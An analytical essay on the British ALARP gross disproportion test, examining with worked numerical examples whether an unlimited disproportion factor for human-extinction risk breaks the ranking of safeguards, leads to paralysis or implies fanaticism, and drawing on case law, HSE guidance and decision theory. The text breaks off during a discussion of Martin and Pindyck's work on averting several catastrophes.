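# Fanaticism and Paralysis Objections to Unlimited Disproportion Factors for Extinction Risk

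## How the gross disproportion test works and where an unlimited factor enters

British health and safety law requires employers and operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and regulators usually call this standard ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". To decide whether a further safeguard is reasonably practicable, the employer or operator, known as the duty holder, compares its cost with the risk it would remove. The duty holder must install a safeguard even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, and may leave it out only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The disproportion factor is the highest ratio of cost to benefit at which the safeguard is still required. In industrial practice, it is usually between 1 and 10.

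Human extinction is difficult to assess with such a test. One natural view is that no cost is too great if it makes extinction less likely, in which case the factor should have no upper limit. Critics raise three objections. An unlimited factor may leave a regulator unable to rank one safeguard above another. It may require more than anyone can do, or forbid every available option, a condition known as paralysis. And it may commit the regulator to fanaticism, the view that one should give up any sure good to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently great harm. The phrase "no upper limit" has more than one meaning, and the strength of these objections depends on which is intended.

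### The test in *Edwards*

The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a timberman killed in a coal mine when part of the side of an underground travelling road, which had a latent defect, fell on him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach, and the Board couldn't prove this. According to a summary of the case by the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2017), more than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports, and the Board's officials had never considered whether this one should have them too.

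Lord Justice Asquith's explanation of the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* has governed the subject since 1949. The owner must make a computation that weighs the amount of risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", needed to avert it. The owner escapes the duty by showing a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The burden of proof is therefore on the party who wants to omit the safeguard, and an owner who never did the computation loses.

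*ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, turns this into a presumption in favour of the safeguard. It says that spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. The guide also warns inspectors that ALARP doesn't oblige anyone to take every measure that could possibly reduce a risk, however theoretical. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide for inspectors, adds that the duty covers only reasonably foreseeable risks and that a company isn't excused because it can't afford a safeguard.

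Not everyone accepts that "gross" belongs in the test. In *Baker v Quantum*, decided by the UK's highest court in 2011, Lord Mance criticised the *Edwards* wording. SHP, a health and safety magazine, identifies his judgment as the lead one. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes the passage, which calls the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that refers only to what is reasonably practicable. Nail's law firm had pressed for a change, and in November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended new legislation that would base the test on what is proportionate, taking the level of risk into account. Two days later the government published its *Nuclear industry principles* (2025) on applying ALARP, which leave the legal duties unchanged.

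Such a reform would shrink the everyday factor but would not change how the test treats extinction risk. If a safeguard's benefit is infinite, lowering the factor from 10 to 1 does not make its cost any more disproportionate.

### The test as a formula

For cases where a duty holder does put numbers on both scales, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's position from the files of the pipeline operators' association, states the test as a ratio. A measure is not worth doing if cost divided by benefit exceeds the disproportion factor. Turn that round, and write the benefit as the value of the loss times the reduction in its probability, and the rule becomes:

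**A safeguard is required if c ≤ D × V × Δp**

Here c is the cost of the safeguard, D is the disproportion factor, V is the monetary value the analyst assigns to the catastrophe, and Δp is the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability of the catastrophe from the baseline risk, which is the probability if nobody adopts the safeguard. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for the staff who oversee hazardous installations, asks that every option for controlling a hazard be measured against the same baseline case, since otherwise their values of Δp wouldn't be comparable.

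UKOPA's draft works through the example of a chemical plant that might explode, killing 20 people and causing 40 major and 200 minor injuries. At the values then in use (£1.25 million for a death, £140,000 for a serious injury and £11,000 for a slight one), the loss from an explosion, V, would be £32.8 million. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year and the plant will run for 25 years, so a measure that eliminated the danger would have a Δp of 0.00025. Multiplying V by Δp gives a benefit of £8,200. With a factor of 10, which the draft treats as about the most anyone would use, the company might have to spend up to £82,000.

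It helps to run the same sum backwards. Fix the cost, and ask how much risk a safeguard must remove before the company has to buy it. The answer is the break-even probability:

**Δp\* = c ÷ (D × V)**

With D at 10, a £50,000 valve at this plant has a break-even probability of about 0.00015 over the plant's life. If the valve removes more risk than that, the company must install it. A £200,000 containment wall has a break-even probability of about 0.0006, which is more than the total risk that could be removed, so the company needn't build the wall even if it would work perfectly.

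D and V enter the formula only as a product, so doubling the disproportion factor has the same effect as doubling the value of the loss. A regulator who wants to be ten times as strict about some harm can multiply either one by ten. For extinction, this means that "the disproportion factor should be unlimited" and "human survival has infinite value" have the same effect in the formula, since either one makes D × V infinite and the break-even probability zero. People who make these claims may still think they are saying different things, one about law and the other about ethics.

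The formula is cruder than the legal test. HSE says there is no simple formula for what is ALARP, UKOPA cautions in its draft that a cost-benefit analysis alone cannot make an ALARP case, and ONR describes the test as primarily qualitative. But anyone applying the qualitative test must still weigh a sacrifice against a risk, and leaving out the numbers doesn't make that easier if one side has no upper bound.

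### How large the factor may be

The law does not fix a value for D. HSE notes in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and that HSE has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion becomes "gross". It uses rules of thumb instead. Its nuclear specialists start from figures that HSE submitted to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high risks to the public. Its specialists in other hazardous industries use similar numbers.

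It is clearer what raises the disproportion factor than how large the factor should be. For a given benefit, HSE allows cost to exceed benefit by more when the individual risk is higher, or when the possible accident is more extensive and severe. The judges in *Edwards* had said something similar. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) cites a second passage from the case, according to which cost should weigh less the greater the risk.

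HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now withdrawn official document on major accident hazards at chemical sites, mentions an infinite factor. It divides risk into bands. In the lowest, "broadly acceptable" band, a site that follows good practice need do nothing more, which amounts to a factor of zero. In the middle band, the factor starts at 1 and rises with the risk towards a suggested maximum of 10. In the top band, where an individual's risk of death is intolerable, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, "implying a very high, or infinite" factor.

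The infinite disproportion factor that HSE's guidance associates with the intolerable band is a poor precedent for an unlimited factor for extinction. The same guidance says that cost-benefit analysis and gross disproportion don't apply in that band. The infinite factor also depends on how probable the harm is, so an operator who reduces the risk enough to leave the band returns to a finite factor and may weigh costs again. An unlimited factor for extinction would never allow this, because it depends on the kind of harm and would apply equally to a chance of one in ten and a chance of one in a trillion.

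### The case for having no limit

The simplest argument for the unlimited factor is extrapolation. If the permitted disproportion rises as the possible consequences get worse, and extinction is the worst consequence, then the factor for extinction should be larger than any factor now in use. This reasonably supports a factor above 10, or at least puts the burden of proof on anyone who would keep a maximum of about 10. But a quantity can rise with severity and still level off, so the argument needs a further premise about extinction to show that the factor should be unlimited.

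In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue for severe limits on genetically modified crops. The core of the paper is a general argument about ruin, by which they mean harm that is total and irreversible and spreads through a whole system. They contrast ruin with local harm, where mistakes do limited damage and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well. Their table comparing the two approaches lists "nuanced cost-benefit" for local harm and "avoid at all costs" for ruin.

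One of the grounds Taleb and colleagues give is irreversibility. They measure a harm by adding up the damage over all the time it lasts, so the sum is infinite if the damage lasts forever. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite gain can balance it. The first step is questionable because, although extinction lasts forever, the future it destroys might not have. If humanity would otherwise have had a very long and very good but finite future, the loss is very large but finite. Taleb and colleagues also point out that destroying all of a system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the system's whole future is lost too. That seems right, and it is a reason for V to jump steeply at the end of the scale, but not to infinity.

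A second ground concerns repetition. Someone who keeps taking a one in ten thousand chance of ruin will eventually be ruined. The probability is about 63 per cent after 10,000 rounds and over 99 per cent after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat "any *genuine* risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable". The mathematics is sound provided that the risk per round doesn't keep falling. But it shows that small risks add up, which the ordinary formula can already accommodate. UKOPA's chemical plant calculation multiplies the yearly chance of an explosion by 25 years for this reason. A regulator who accepts the point should add up exposures over a long enough period, and can do so with a finite D and a finite V. Taleb and colleagues also limit their claim to "genuine" risks. They think that some risks have a probability of practically zero because the earth has come through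 trillions of natural variations, so even they don't want to respond to every possibility that somebody can describe.

British safety regulation also depends heavily on learning. HSE's inspectors ask first whether a site follows established good practice, and their view of what is reasonably practicable changes as knowledge of a hazard improves. After an extinction, nobody would be left to revise the guidance. Taleb and colleagues use this point against any approach that waits for evidence of harm, because evidence of ruin arrives only with the ruin itself. This is probably their most persuasive argument. It supports acting before an accident, on theory and indirect evidence, but it does not show how much a regulator should spend on doing so.

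Taleb and colleagues think that ruin lies outside cost-benefit analysis altogether. Under their principle, people should not take actions that could cause ruin, or should modify those actions until they no longer could. ALARP instead assumes that an activity is going ahead with some remaining risk, and is used to decide how much more protection it needs. Applying the view about ruin to the ALARP test produces an unlimited disproportion factor, which Taleb and colleagues don't propose themselves.

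People have recently tried this with artificial intelligence. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that safety practices for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, often fit badly with established risk management. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want to improve the fit by using methods from safety engineering, in particular the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A conventional risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity, but if deploying an AI model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, they write, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this conundrum, because a risk owner who judges further risk reduction to be grossly disproportionate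 to the improvement gained may deploy the system anyway.

If the severity is infinite, then V is infinite, and so is D × V × Δp for every safeguard with any effect at all. No finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite improvement, so the risk owner whom Feakins and colleagues describe can never reach the judgement that would permit deployment. The break-even probability, c ÷ (D × V), is then zero for any finite cost. If D × V is finite, however large, the break-even probability is above zero and some safeguards fall below it, which gives the risk owner a stopping point. ALARP therefore eases the conundrum only if someone has already decided that D × V is finite, and it doesn't help with that decision, which is the hard part.

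### Three readings of "any cost is justified"

People who say that any cost is justified to reduce the risk of extinction could have at least three different things in mind.

On the first reading, extinction is literally infinitely bad. Either V or D is infinite, and the formula is unchanged. If the irreversibility argument supports anything, it supports this reading. Every safeguard with a positive Δp becomes mandatory, and all of them have the same infinite benefit.

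Another possibility is lexical priority, under which any gain on the first criterion outweighs every gain on the second, much as any word beginning with "a" comes before every word beginning with "b" in a dictionary. A lexical regulator compares probabilities of extinction first and considers cost only to break ties, so the rule involves no V and no multiplication. "Avoid at all costs" is perhaps closest to this rule, although Taleb and colleagues derive the slogan from an infinite harm. Lexical priority and infinite value make the same safeguards mandatory, but a lexical regulator can still prefer a safeguard that removes twice as much risk as another, whereas a regulator who multiplies by infinity gets the same answer for both.

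European product law has come close to such a rule for more ordinary harms. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, examine the European Commission's original draft, which required providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", regardless of cost. The Commission had earlier insisted on a similar reading for medical devices. The bodies that certify the devices responded that they no longer knew where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep considering costs but record them in a separate document. This is only one industry, but a rule that excluded cost seems to have made the weighing of costs there less visible.

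On the third reading, the factor is finite for every harm but rises without limit as harms get worse. This is the natural way to extend HSE's practice of allowing more disproportion for greater risks. It is a much weaker claim than the other two. It implies that for any cost and any reduction in probability, some severity of harm would justify the cost, but not that extinction is that severe. Because D × V is finite for the actual size of the loss, the break-even probability is above zero, and the regulator may reject a safeguard that reduces the probability too little. Someone who finds the third reading plausible might assert the first without noticing, since "no upper limit" describes both.

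Strictly, then, only infinite value and lexical priority justify any cost by any reduction in extinction risk.

### Four safeguards

Suppose a regulator must decide on four safeguards against human extinction. The regulator values the loss at $10 million for each of the 8 billion people alive, so V, the total value of the loss, is $80 quadrillion ($8 × 10¹⁶). The $10 million is a value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. V would be higher if it included future generations.

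Safeguards A and B are effective and cheap for what they do. Safeguard C is enormously expensive and removes a modest amount of risk. The last safeguard is labelled E, since D already stands for the disproportion factor. It addresses a remote pathway, and its Δp is only what its proponents claim. A pathway is a described sequence of events by which a system could lead to the catastrophe.

| Safeguard | Cost | Δp | Benefit (V × Δp) | Cost ÷ benefit | Break-even probability at D = 10 |
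|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 million | 10⁻⁵ | $800 billion | 0.00025 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| B | $5 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | $4 trillion | 0.00125 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁹ |
| C | $500 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | $160 billion | 3.1 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| E | $1 billion | 10⁻¹² (claimed) | $80,000 | 12,500 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ |

A safeguard is mandatory when its ratio of cost to benefit is no greater than D. A and B pass at any factor in use and would easily pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, so justifying them requires no special treatment of extinction. C is the only one of the four for which the choice among HSE's rules of thumb matters. Its ratio is just over 3, so the regulator would require it at a factor of 10 but not at 2 or 3. If C's true Δp were a quarter of the estimate, it would fail at 10 as well, and UKOPA's draft warns that the inputs to such analyses can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more for ordinary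 industrial accidents.

E fails at a factor of 10 because its claimed reduction in risk is 1,250 times too small. With an infinite V, or with lexical priority, the regulator must still buy E along with the other three, because its proponents claim it removes some risk and neither reading requires more than that.

If the factor is finite but has no ceiling, whether the regulator requires E depends on how fast the factor grows. Suppose D goes up by 1 each time the death toll is multiplied by ten. D is then about 9.9 for 8 billion deaths, and the regulator requires A, B and C but rejects E. Suppose instead that D is 10 for a thousand deaths and rises in proportion to the toll. D is then 80 million for extinction, and E, with its ratio of 12,500, becomes mandatory. Neither schedule has an upper limit. HSE's guidance allows the factor to rise with risk but doesn't specify how quickly, so it gives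 no reason to prefer one schedule to the other.

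## Whether the test can still rank safeguards

A regulator can rarely adopt every safeguard at once, so it needs to know which to adopt first and when to stop. Critics' first objection to an unlimited disproportion factor is that if extinction is infinitely bad, the regulator has no reason to prefer a safeguard that removes a lot of risk to one that removes hardly any. Whether they are right depends on whether "no upper limit" means infinite value, lexical priority, or a finite factor that can rise without limit.

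### Infinite value and the coin toss

Philosophers have studied infinite stakes mostly through Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God. Pascal reasoned that if God exists, believers gain an infinite reward. Any chance that God exists therefore gives believing an infinite expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability). Not believing has only a finite expected value, so a rational person should try to believe. The case for an unlimited factor has the same structure, because in both arguments the stake is so large that its probability doesn't matter as long as it is above zero.

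Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if all his premises are true. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and tries to believe in God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as the wager. The same is true of wagering only if a die lands on six, or only if a lottery ticket wins. Hájek calls these mixed strategies, because they leave it to chance which of two actions a person takes. He is developing a point that Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff made in the 1980s. He adds that whatever people do, even if they ignore the question and go for a beer, there is some chance that they will end up believing. Every action therefore has infinite expected value, so the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

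The same thing happens to the four safeguards if V is infinite. Safeguards A and E have the same infinite benefit. So does tossing a coin to decide whether to adopt A, because the benefit is still infinite when the expected reduction in risk is halved. Subtracting the costs makes no difference, since infinity minus $200 million is still infinity. Doing nothing is probably just as good, because a regulator who does nothing today might still adopt A next year.

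This result is odd because the reading looked like the strictest one. A regulator who applies the formula to one safeguard at a time must still adopt each of them, but one who compares the options by expected value finds that they all tie and may choose any of them. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, calls this the problem of permissiveness and illustrates it with a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but the first has a 20 per cent risk of a fatal reaction, the second 1 per cent and the third one in a hundred million. The doctor should obviously choose the third. If death is infinitely bad, though, all three have an expected value of minus infinity, and the doctor may choose the first.

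The formula multiplies V by Δp in one step, but a regulator could instead calculate the expected loss with and without A and subtract one from the other. If V is finite, both methods give the same answer. If V is infinite, both expected losses are infinite unless A removes the risk entirely, and infinity minus infinity is undefined in the number system that Bartha (2007) uses to set out Pascal's argument in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*. In that case, the regulator can't even establish by subtraction that A is better than nothing.

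The natural reply is that when two safeguards tie, the regulator should pick the one that removes more risk. George Schlesinger proposed a tie-breaker of this kind for Pascal's Wager, in which we choose, among actions with the same infinite expected value, the one that makes the prize most likely. Hájek finds this plausible but points out that it is an extra principle, which Pascal never used. Since every comparison between safeguards ends in a tie, expected value never settles the choice, and the regulator is ranking by Δp alone, which is lexical priority. The objection therefore succeeds against infinite value, and someone who answers it in this way has moved to the second reading.

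### Restoring an order

A lexical regulator ranks the safeguards by Δp, in the order B, A, C, E. Tossing a coin to decide on A now ranks between A and C, as it should. Smith's doctor can also choose once Smith gives each outcome one score for deaths and a second, lower-priority score for lesser harms such as headaches. The third medicine is then best because it has the lowest expected number of deaths.

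Another way to rank infinite values is to use the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway constructed. Among them, the infinite number ω behaves much like an ordinary number, so half of ω is less than ω, and ω + 1 is more. If V is ω, the benefit of A is ten million times that of E. Hájek shows that this makes the coin toss worse than the wager, provided that nobody assigns God an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Multiplying an infinite value by such a probability could give a finite result. He also objects that Pascal thought of salvation as the best thing possible, whereas there is always a larger surreal number. That objection needn't trouble a regulator, who can rank safeguards against extinction without believing that nothing could be worse than extinction.

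Bartha keeps the ordinary infinity but compares outcomes with each other instead of assigning each a separate value. Standard decision theory derives the rule of maximising expected value from a few conditions on a person's preferences. Infinite values violate several of these, including the condition that a better chance of the same prize is always preferable. Bartha keeps this condition and gives up only continuity, which says that if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is equally good. He uses relative utilities, which measure how good one outcome is compared with another, relative to a fixed base point. An outcome is infinitely good relative to a second one if a person would exchange the second for a gamble that gives any chance of the first, however small, and otherwise gives the base point.

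We can apply this to extinction by making extinction the base point and comparing every outcome with the best one, in which humanity survives and nobody has paid for a safeguard. The best outcome scores 1 and extinction scores 0. Survival after spending $5 billion also scores 1, because someone with these preferences wouldn't accept any extra chance of extinction to get the money back. The expected score of a safeguard is therefore the probability that humanity survives if the regulator adopts it, and the order is again B, A, C, E.

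For this method to work, the regulator needs a base point no better than any of the possible outcomes, a best outcome to compare the others with, and a finite number of actions and possible states of the world. The regulator must also already be willing to give up any finite good for any chance of the infinite one, since Bartha's definition explicitly starts from someone with that preference. He shows that a person with this preference can be consistent, but this gives no reason to adopt it.

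Bartha later worked with Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel on a lexical version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against serious threats before the science is settled. As Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) explain in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, each outcome again has two utilities. The first is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, and the second covers ordinary costs and benefits. Stefánsson (2024) points out in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that maximising the expected value of the first therefore means minimising the probability of catastrophe. The regulator can rank B above A without precise probabilities if it knows that B removes more risk.

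The model needs a line between catastrophes and everything else. Stefánsson grants, for the sake of argument, that extinction may provide one, since humanity either dies out or doesn't. Most other disasters come in degrees. In his example, a government is deciding how to respond to a virus, and the outbreak counts as a catastrophe once a certain number of patients are in intensive care. If that number is exact, a single extra patient can determine whether any economic gain could justify a policy.

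If the line between acceptable and catastrophic outcomes is vague, the ranking can become cyclic. Suppose each policy in a long series puts one more patient in intensive care than the last and brings in some more money. One more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, so each policy is better than the one before it. But the last policy is clearly catastrophic, so it is worse than the first. Stefánsson thinks the main way out is to say that in some of these choices neither option is permissible, which doesn't help a government that has to choose.

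A rule that applies only to extinction avoids the circularity, but it treats a disaster that kills all but a few thousand people as an ordinary harm, except insofar as the disaster makes later extinction more likely. If the regulator extends the rule to near-extinction, it has to decide how near counts, and that decision reintroduces the circularity.

The more serious weakness for a regulator is that cost hardly ever affects the ranking. B costs 25 times as much as A and removes only five times as much risk, yet it ranks first. Even a 50 per cent chance of buying B ranks above buying A for certain. If engineers redesigned A to remove 1 per cent more risk and its price rose from $200 million to $400 billion, a lexical regulator would prefer the new version. Cost would matter only when two estimates of Δp were exactly equal, which almost never happens.

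Stefánsson reports that those who proposed the lexical model defend it on practical grounds. They argue that even if no value really has absolute priority, the model may be a good enough approximation when probabilities are too uncertain for ordinary calculations. This may be reasonable when deciding whether to act against a hazard at all. It is less convincing when deciding which safeguard to buy, because the price is often the figure the regulator knows best. The objection is therefore partly right about lexical priority, which does rank safeguards but leaves out their price, a factor that any sensible order of purchases has to include.

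### A large finite factor

None of this happens if D and V are finite. The ratio of weighted benefit to cost is D × V × Δp ÷ c, and D × V is the same for all four safeguards because they protect against the same loss. The regulator can therefore rank them by Δp ÷ c, the reduction in risk per dollar, without knowing D or V. Per billion dollars, A reduces the risk by 5 × 10⁻⁵, B by 10⁻⁵, C by 4 × 10⁻⁹ and E by 10⁻¹², so the order is A, B, C, E. Multiplying V by a thousand to include future generations doesn't change that order.

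Hájek reaches a similar conclusion about Pascal's Wager. One of his reformulations replaces the infinite reward with a finite one large enough to persuade even the most sceptical person who gives God a positive, finite probability. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is then strictly worse than wagering outright. Hájek notes the irony that Pascal, given his other premises, could have proved his conclusion with a large enough finite reward but not with an infinite one.

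The size of V can affect the order if the regulator may adopt only one safeguard and wants the largest benefit minus cost. With V at $80 quadrillion, B is best by this measure, followed by A. E comes third because its net loss is only about $1 billion, while C's is $340 billion. If V were a little over three times as large, C would overtake E, giving the lexical order of B, A, C, E, which no further increase in V would change. So someone drawn to lexical priority may just be thinking of a choice like this, with V so large that cost no longer matters. However, ALARP uses the ratio of cost to benefit, and the order by that ratio never changes with V.

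Raising D does change where the regulator stops. With D at 10, a safeguard must remove at least 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ of risk per billion dollars. C is above that line and E is below it. Raising D to 100 lowers the line to 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, which still excludes E, but at 12,500 E qualifies too. With an infinite factor, the line is at zero. Against a large finite factor, the first objection therefore applies only to where the regulator stops. Critics may reasonably say that the line is too low and that the regulator will have to pay for safeguards that do almost nothing, although the test still ranks those safeguards last.

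### Spending a fixed budget

If the order doesn't depend on V, perhaps the regulator can do without V and avoid having to say what human survival is worth. A government could set aside a fixed sum for reducing extinction risk and fund safeguards in order of risk reduction per dollar until the money runs out.

A budget also makes lexical priority more sensible. With $5 billion, a regulator could buy either B or, if they existed, 25 safeguards like A, which together would remove about five times as much risk as B. A lexical regulator who compares everything the budget could buy, instead of one safeguard at a time, will choose the 25. Cost matters again because money spent on one safeguard can't be spent on another.

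Safeguards usually can't be bought in fractions, so working strictly down the list can be a mistake. With $5.1 billion, the regulator would buy A and then be $100 million short of the price of B, although B alone would have removed five times as much risk. The figures for Δp are also correct only if the safeguards work independently. If A and B block the same pathway, B may remove much less risk once A is in place, so the regulator has to recalculate after each purchase.

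A budget is also a poor substitute for a stopping rule. With $10 billion, the regulator buys A and B and has $4.8 billion left. C costs far more than that, so the regulator buys E, the next safeguard it can afford, because it still has money. With a finite D × V, the regulator could have rejected E and returned the money.

Deciding how large the budget should be also requires a judgement about the value of the loss. A government that adds $500 billion to the budget to pay for C lowers the probability of extinction by 2 × 10⁻⁶, so it values avoiding extinction at $250 quadrillion or more. If it refuses because C costs too much for what it does, it is acting on a lower figure. It may never write the figure down, but it has made the same judgement as in choosing D × V. A budget also doesn't fit easily with British safety law. The duty holder pays for the safeguards, and ONR's guidance, as noted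 earlier, doesn't accept inability to afford one as an excuse.

Risk reduction per dollar also works as a common measure only if all the safeguards protect against the same loss. A 10⁻⁵ reduction in extinction risk is worth the same whether it comes from preventing an engineered plague or an asteroid strike. But suppose that, for the same $200 million as A, the government could reduce the probability of a pandemic that kills 100 million people by 10⁻³, which is a hundred times A's reduction in risk but for a much smaller disaster. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne's extension of the lexical model allows people either to rank one kind of catastrophe strictly above another or to trade the two off. In their example, one person would never accept limiting the freedom of a suspect whom no court has convicted, while another would accept it if it might prevent a terrorist attack.

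To trade off the pandemic against extinction, the government needs to know how many such pandemics would be as bad as extinction, but it doesn't need a price for either. The break-even number here is 100. A government that counts only deaths will put the number at 80 and buy the pandemic safeguard first. If it also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, the number may be far higher than 100, in which case A comes first. If extinction has lexical priority, A comes first even if the other safeguard would prevent an otherwise certain pandemic, unless preventing that pandemic would also reduce the risk of extinction by at least as much as A does.

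## How the test comes to require everything or forbid everything

Critics also object that an unlimited disproportion factor leads to paralysis, through either exhaustion or contradiction. Exhaustion occurs when each safeguard passes the test on its own but together they cost more than society has. A regulator who can rank the safeguards still has to know when to stop buying them. Contradiction occurs when a safeguard lowers the risk of extinction by one route and raises it by another, so a rule against any such risk forbids both adopting the safeguard and leaving it out.

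### Safeguards that pass one at a time

Safeguards A, B, C and E together cost about $506 billion. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so even a regulator with an infinite factor could afford all four. But a hundred thousand safeguards like E, each addressing its own remote pathway, would cost $100 trillion. Together they would remove a risk of 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of what A removes for $200 million. Either an infinite factor or lexical priority would make all of them mandatory. People can describe remote pathways without limit, so no budget could cover every required safeguard.

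A finite factor at least limits the total bill. Each safeguard may cost up to D × V × Δp, and together they can't remove more than the baseline risk, so the whole list can cost at most D × V times the baseline risk. With V at $80 quadrillion and D at 10, that limit reaches $100 trillion, about a year of world output, when the baseline risk is only 1 in 8,000. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk over the coming century. At that level, the limit is more than 1,300 years of world output, too high to constrain spending in practice. Two hundred safeguards like C would use up a year's output, and each would pass comfortably at a factor of 10. So a finite factor can also exhaust the world's output if the risk is high and there are enough expensive safeguards.

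The limit holds only if the regulator works out each Δp after allowing for the safeguards already in place. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* illustrates why with engineered pathogens. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that such a pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10 per cent chance that an outbreak of that size leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 per cent. Safer research practices would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

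A regulator who measured both measures' effects against the original baseline would credit them with removing the whole 1 per cent, although a quarter of it remains. HSE's advice to use the same baseline for every option suits a choice between alternatives, but it overstates the benefit of adopting several at once. If D × V is finite, correcting this mistake helps with exhaustion, because each new measure removes less risk than it would alone, and eventually the reduction from the next one falls below the break-even probability. If D × V is infinite, the correction makes no difference, because a measure that removes a millionth of a percentage point is still mandatory.

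Someone might reply that no rule can oblige a government to spend money that doesn't exist, so the rule must mean that the government should do as much as it can. It would then choose the affordable set of safeguards that removes the most risk, like a regulator with a fixed budget. This makes the rule possible to follow, but the budget would be everything society could conceivably give up.

A private company that can't afford every safeguard on the list must give up the activity, because being unable to pay is no excuse. A government can't escape the requirement by giving up the activity.

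### What overshooting would look like

Shulman and Thornley's main target is an argument popular among longtermists, people who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future. The argument is that governments should do more to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters because it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley agree that governments should do more, but they think this argument "overshoots" because it also implies that governments should impose extreme burdens on people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk of existential catastrophe.

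They think this would happen in practice as well as in principle, and list some things a government could do. It could slow down technologies that pose even very small risks by paying researchers large salaries to work on something else. It could build self-sustaining colonies, in remote places or deep underground, whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation and never have contact with the outside world again. The United States could pay other countries large fees for permission to monitor their water for new pathogens. Doing all this quickly would make it more expensive. To pay for it, the government would have to raise taxes and cut spending on whatever has little effect on existential risk, including Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks, art and sport. People might also go without cures for diseases because regulators had been so cautious about new technology.

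Shulman and Thornley conclude that no democratic government could adopt and sustain such a policy, because most citizens would stop supporting it. The case for the policy assumes only that the future population might be enormous and that future people's lives matter, not that anything has infinite value. A regulator with an infinite factor would have to go even further.

This is mainly an argument about politics, and it doesn't show that the longtermist valuation is wrong. Someone who accepts the valuation could reply that the voters are mistaken, but that wouldn't help a regulator much, since a programme that the next government abolishes won't protect anyone for long. A smaller programme that lasts could easily remove more risk. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that people who fear that longtermists would use the state to impose heavy burdens may exclude them from policy altogether,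 which would be worse for present and future people alike.

They also argue that the extreme policy wouldn't achieve much more than a moderate one. The most promising measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and the expensive ones that fail it would do less good once the others were in place. This should reassure anyone willing to accept a little remaining risk. But a regulator who applied an unlimited factor couldn't accept any, and would have to pay for the extreme policy even after agreeing that it would add very little.

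### Why large projects can't be judged separately

Exhaustion can also arise in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without a disproportion factor. The $10 million value of a statistical life behind V might come from people who would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Most of them couldn't pay $10 million to escape certain death. The figure is a price for small reductions in risk, and it becomes unreliable when the total reduction or the total bill is large.

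In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) examine this problem for governments that face several disasters at once. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes that a project is too small to change how well off people are overall, which is often false of projects to avert global catastrophes.

In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless someone averts them. Each will halve consumption, so if both happen, people will have a quarter of what they would otherwise have had. Averting either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both now and at the later date. Martin and Pindyck assume that a given loss hurts more when people are poorer. They measure welfare as minus the sum of 1/consumption at the two dates, so a figure closer to zero is better.

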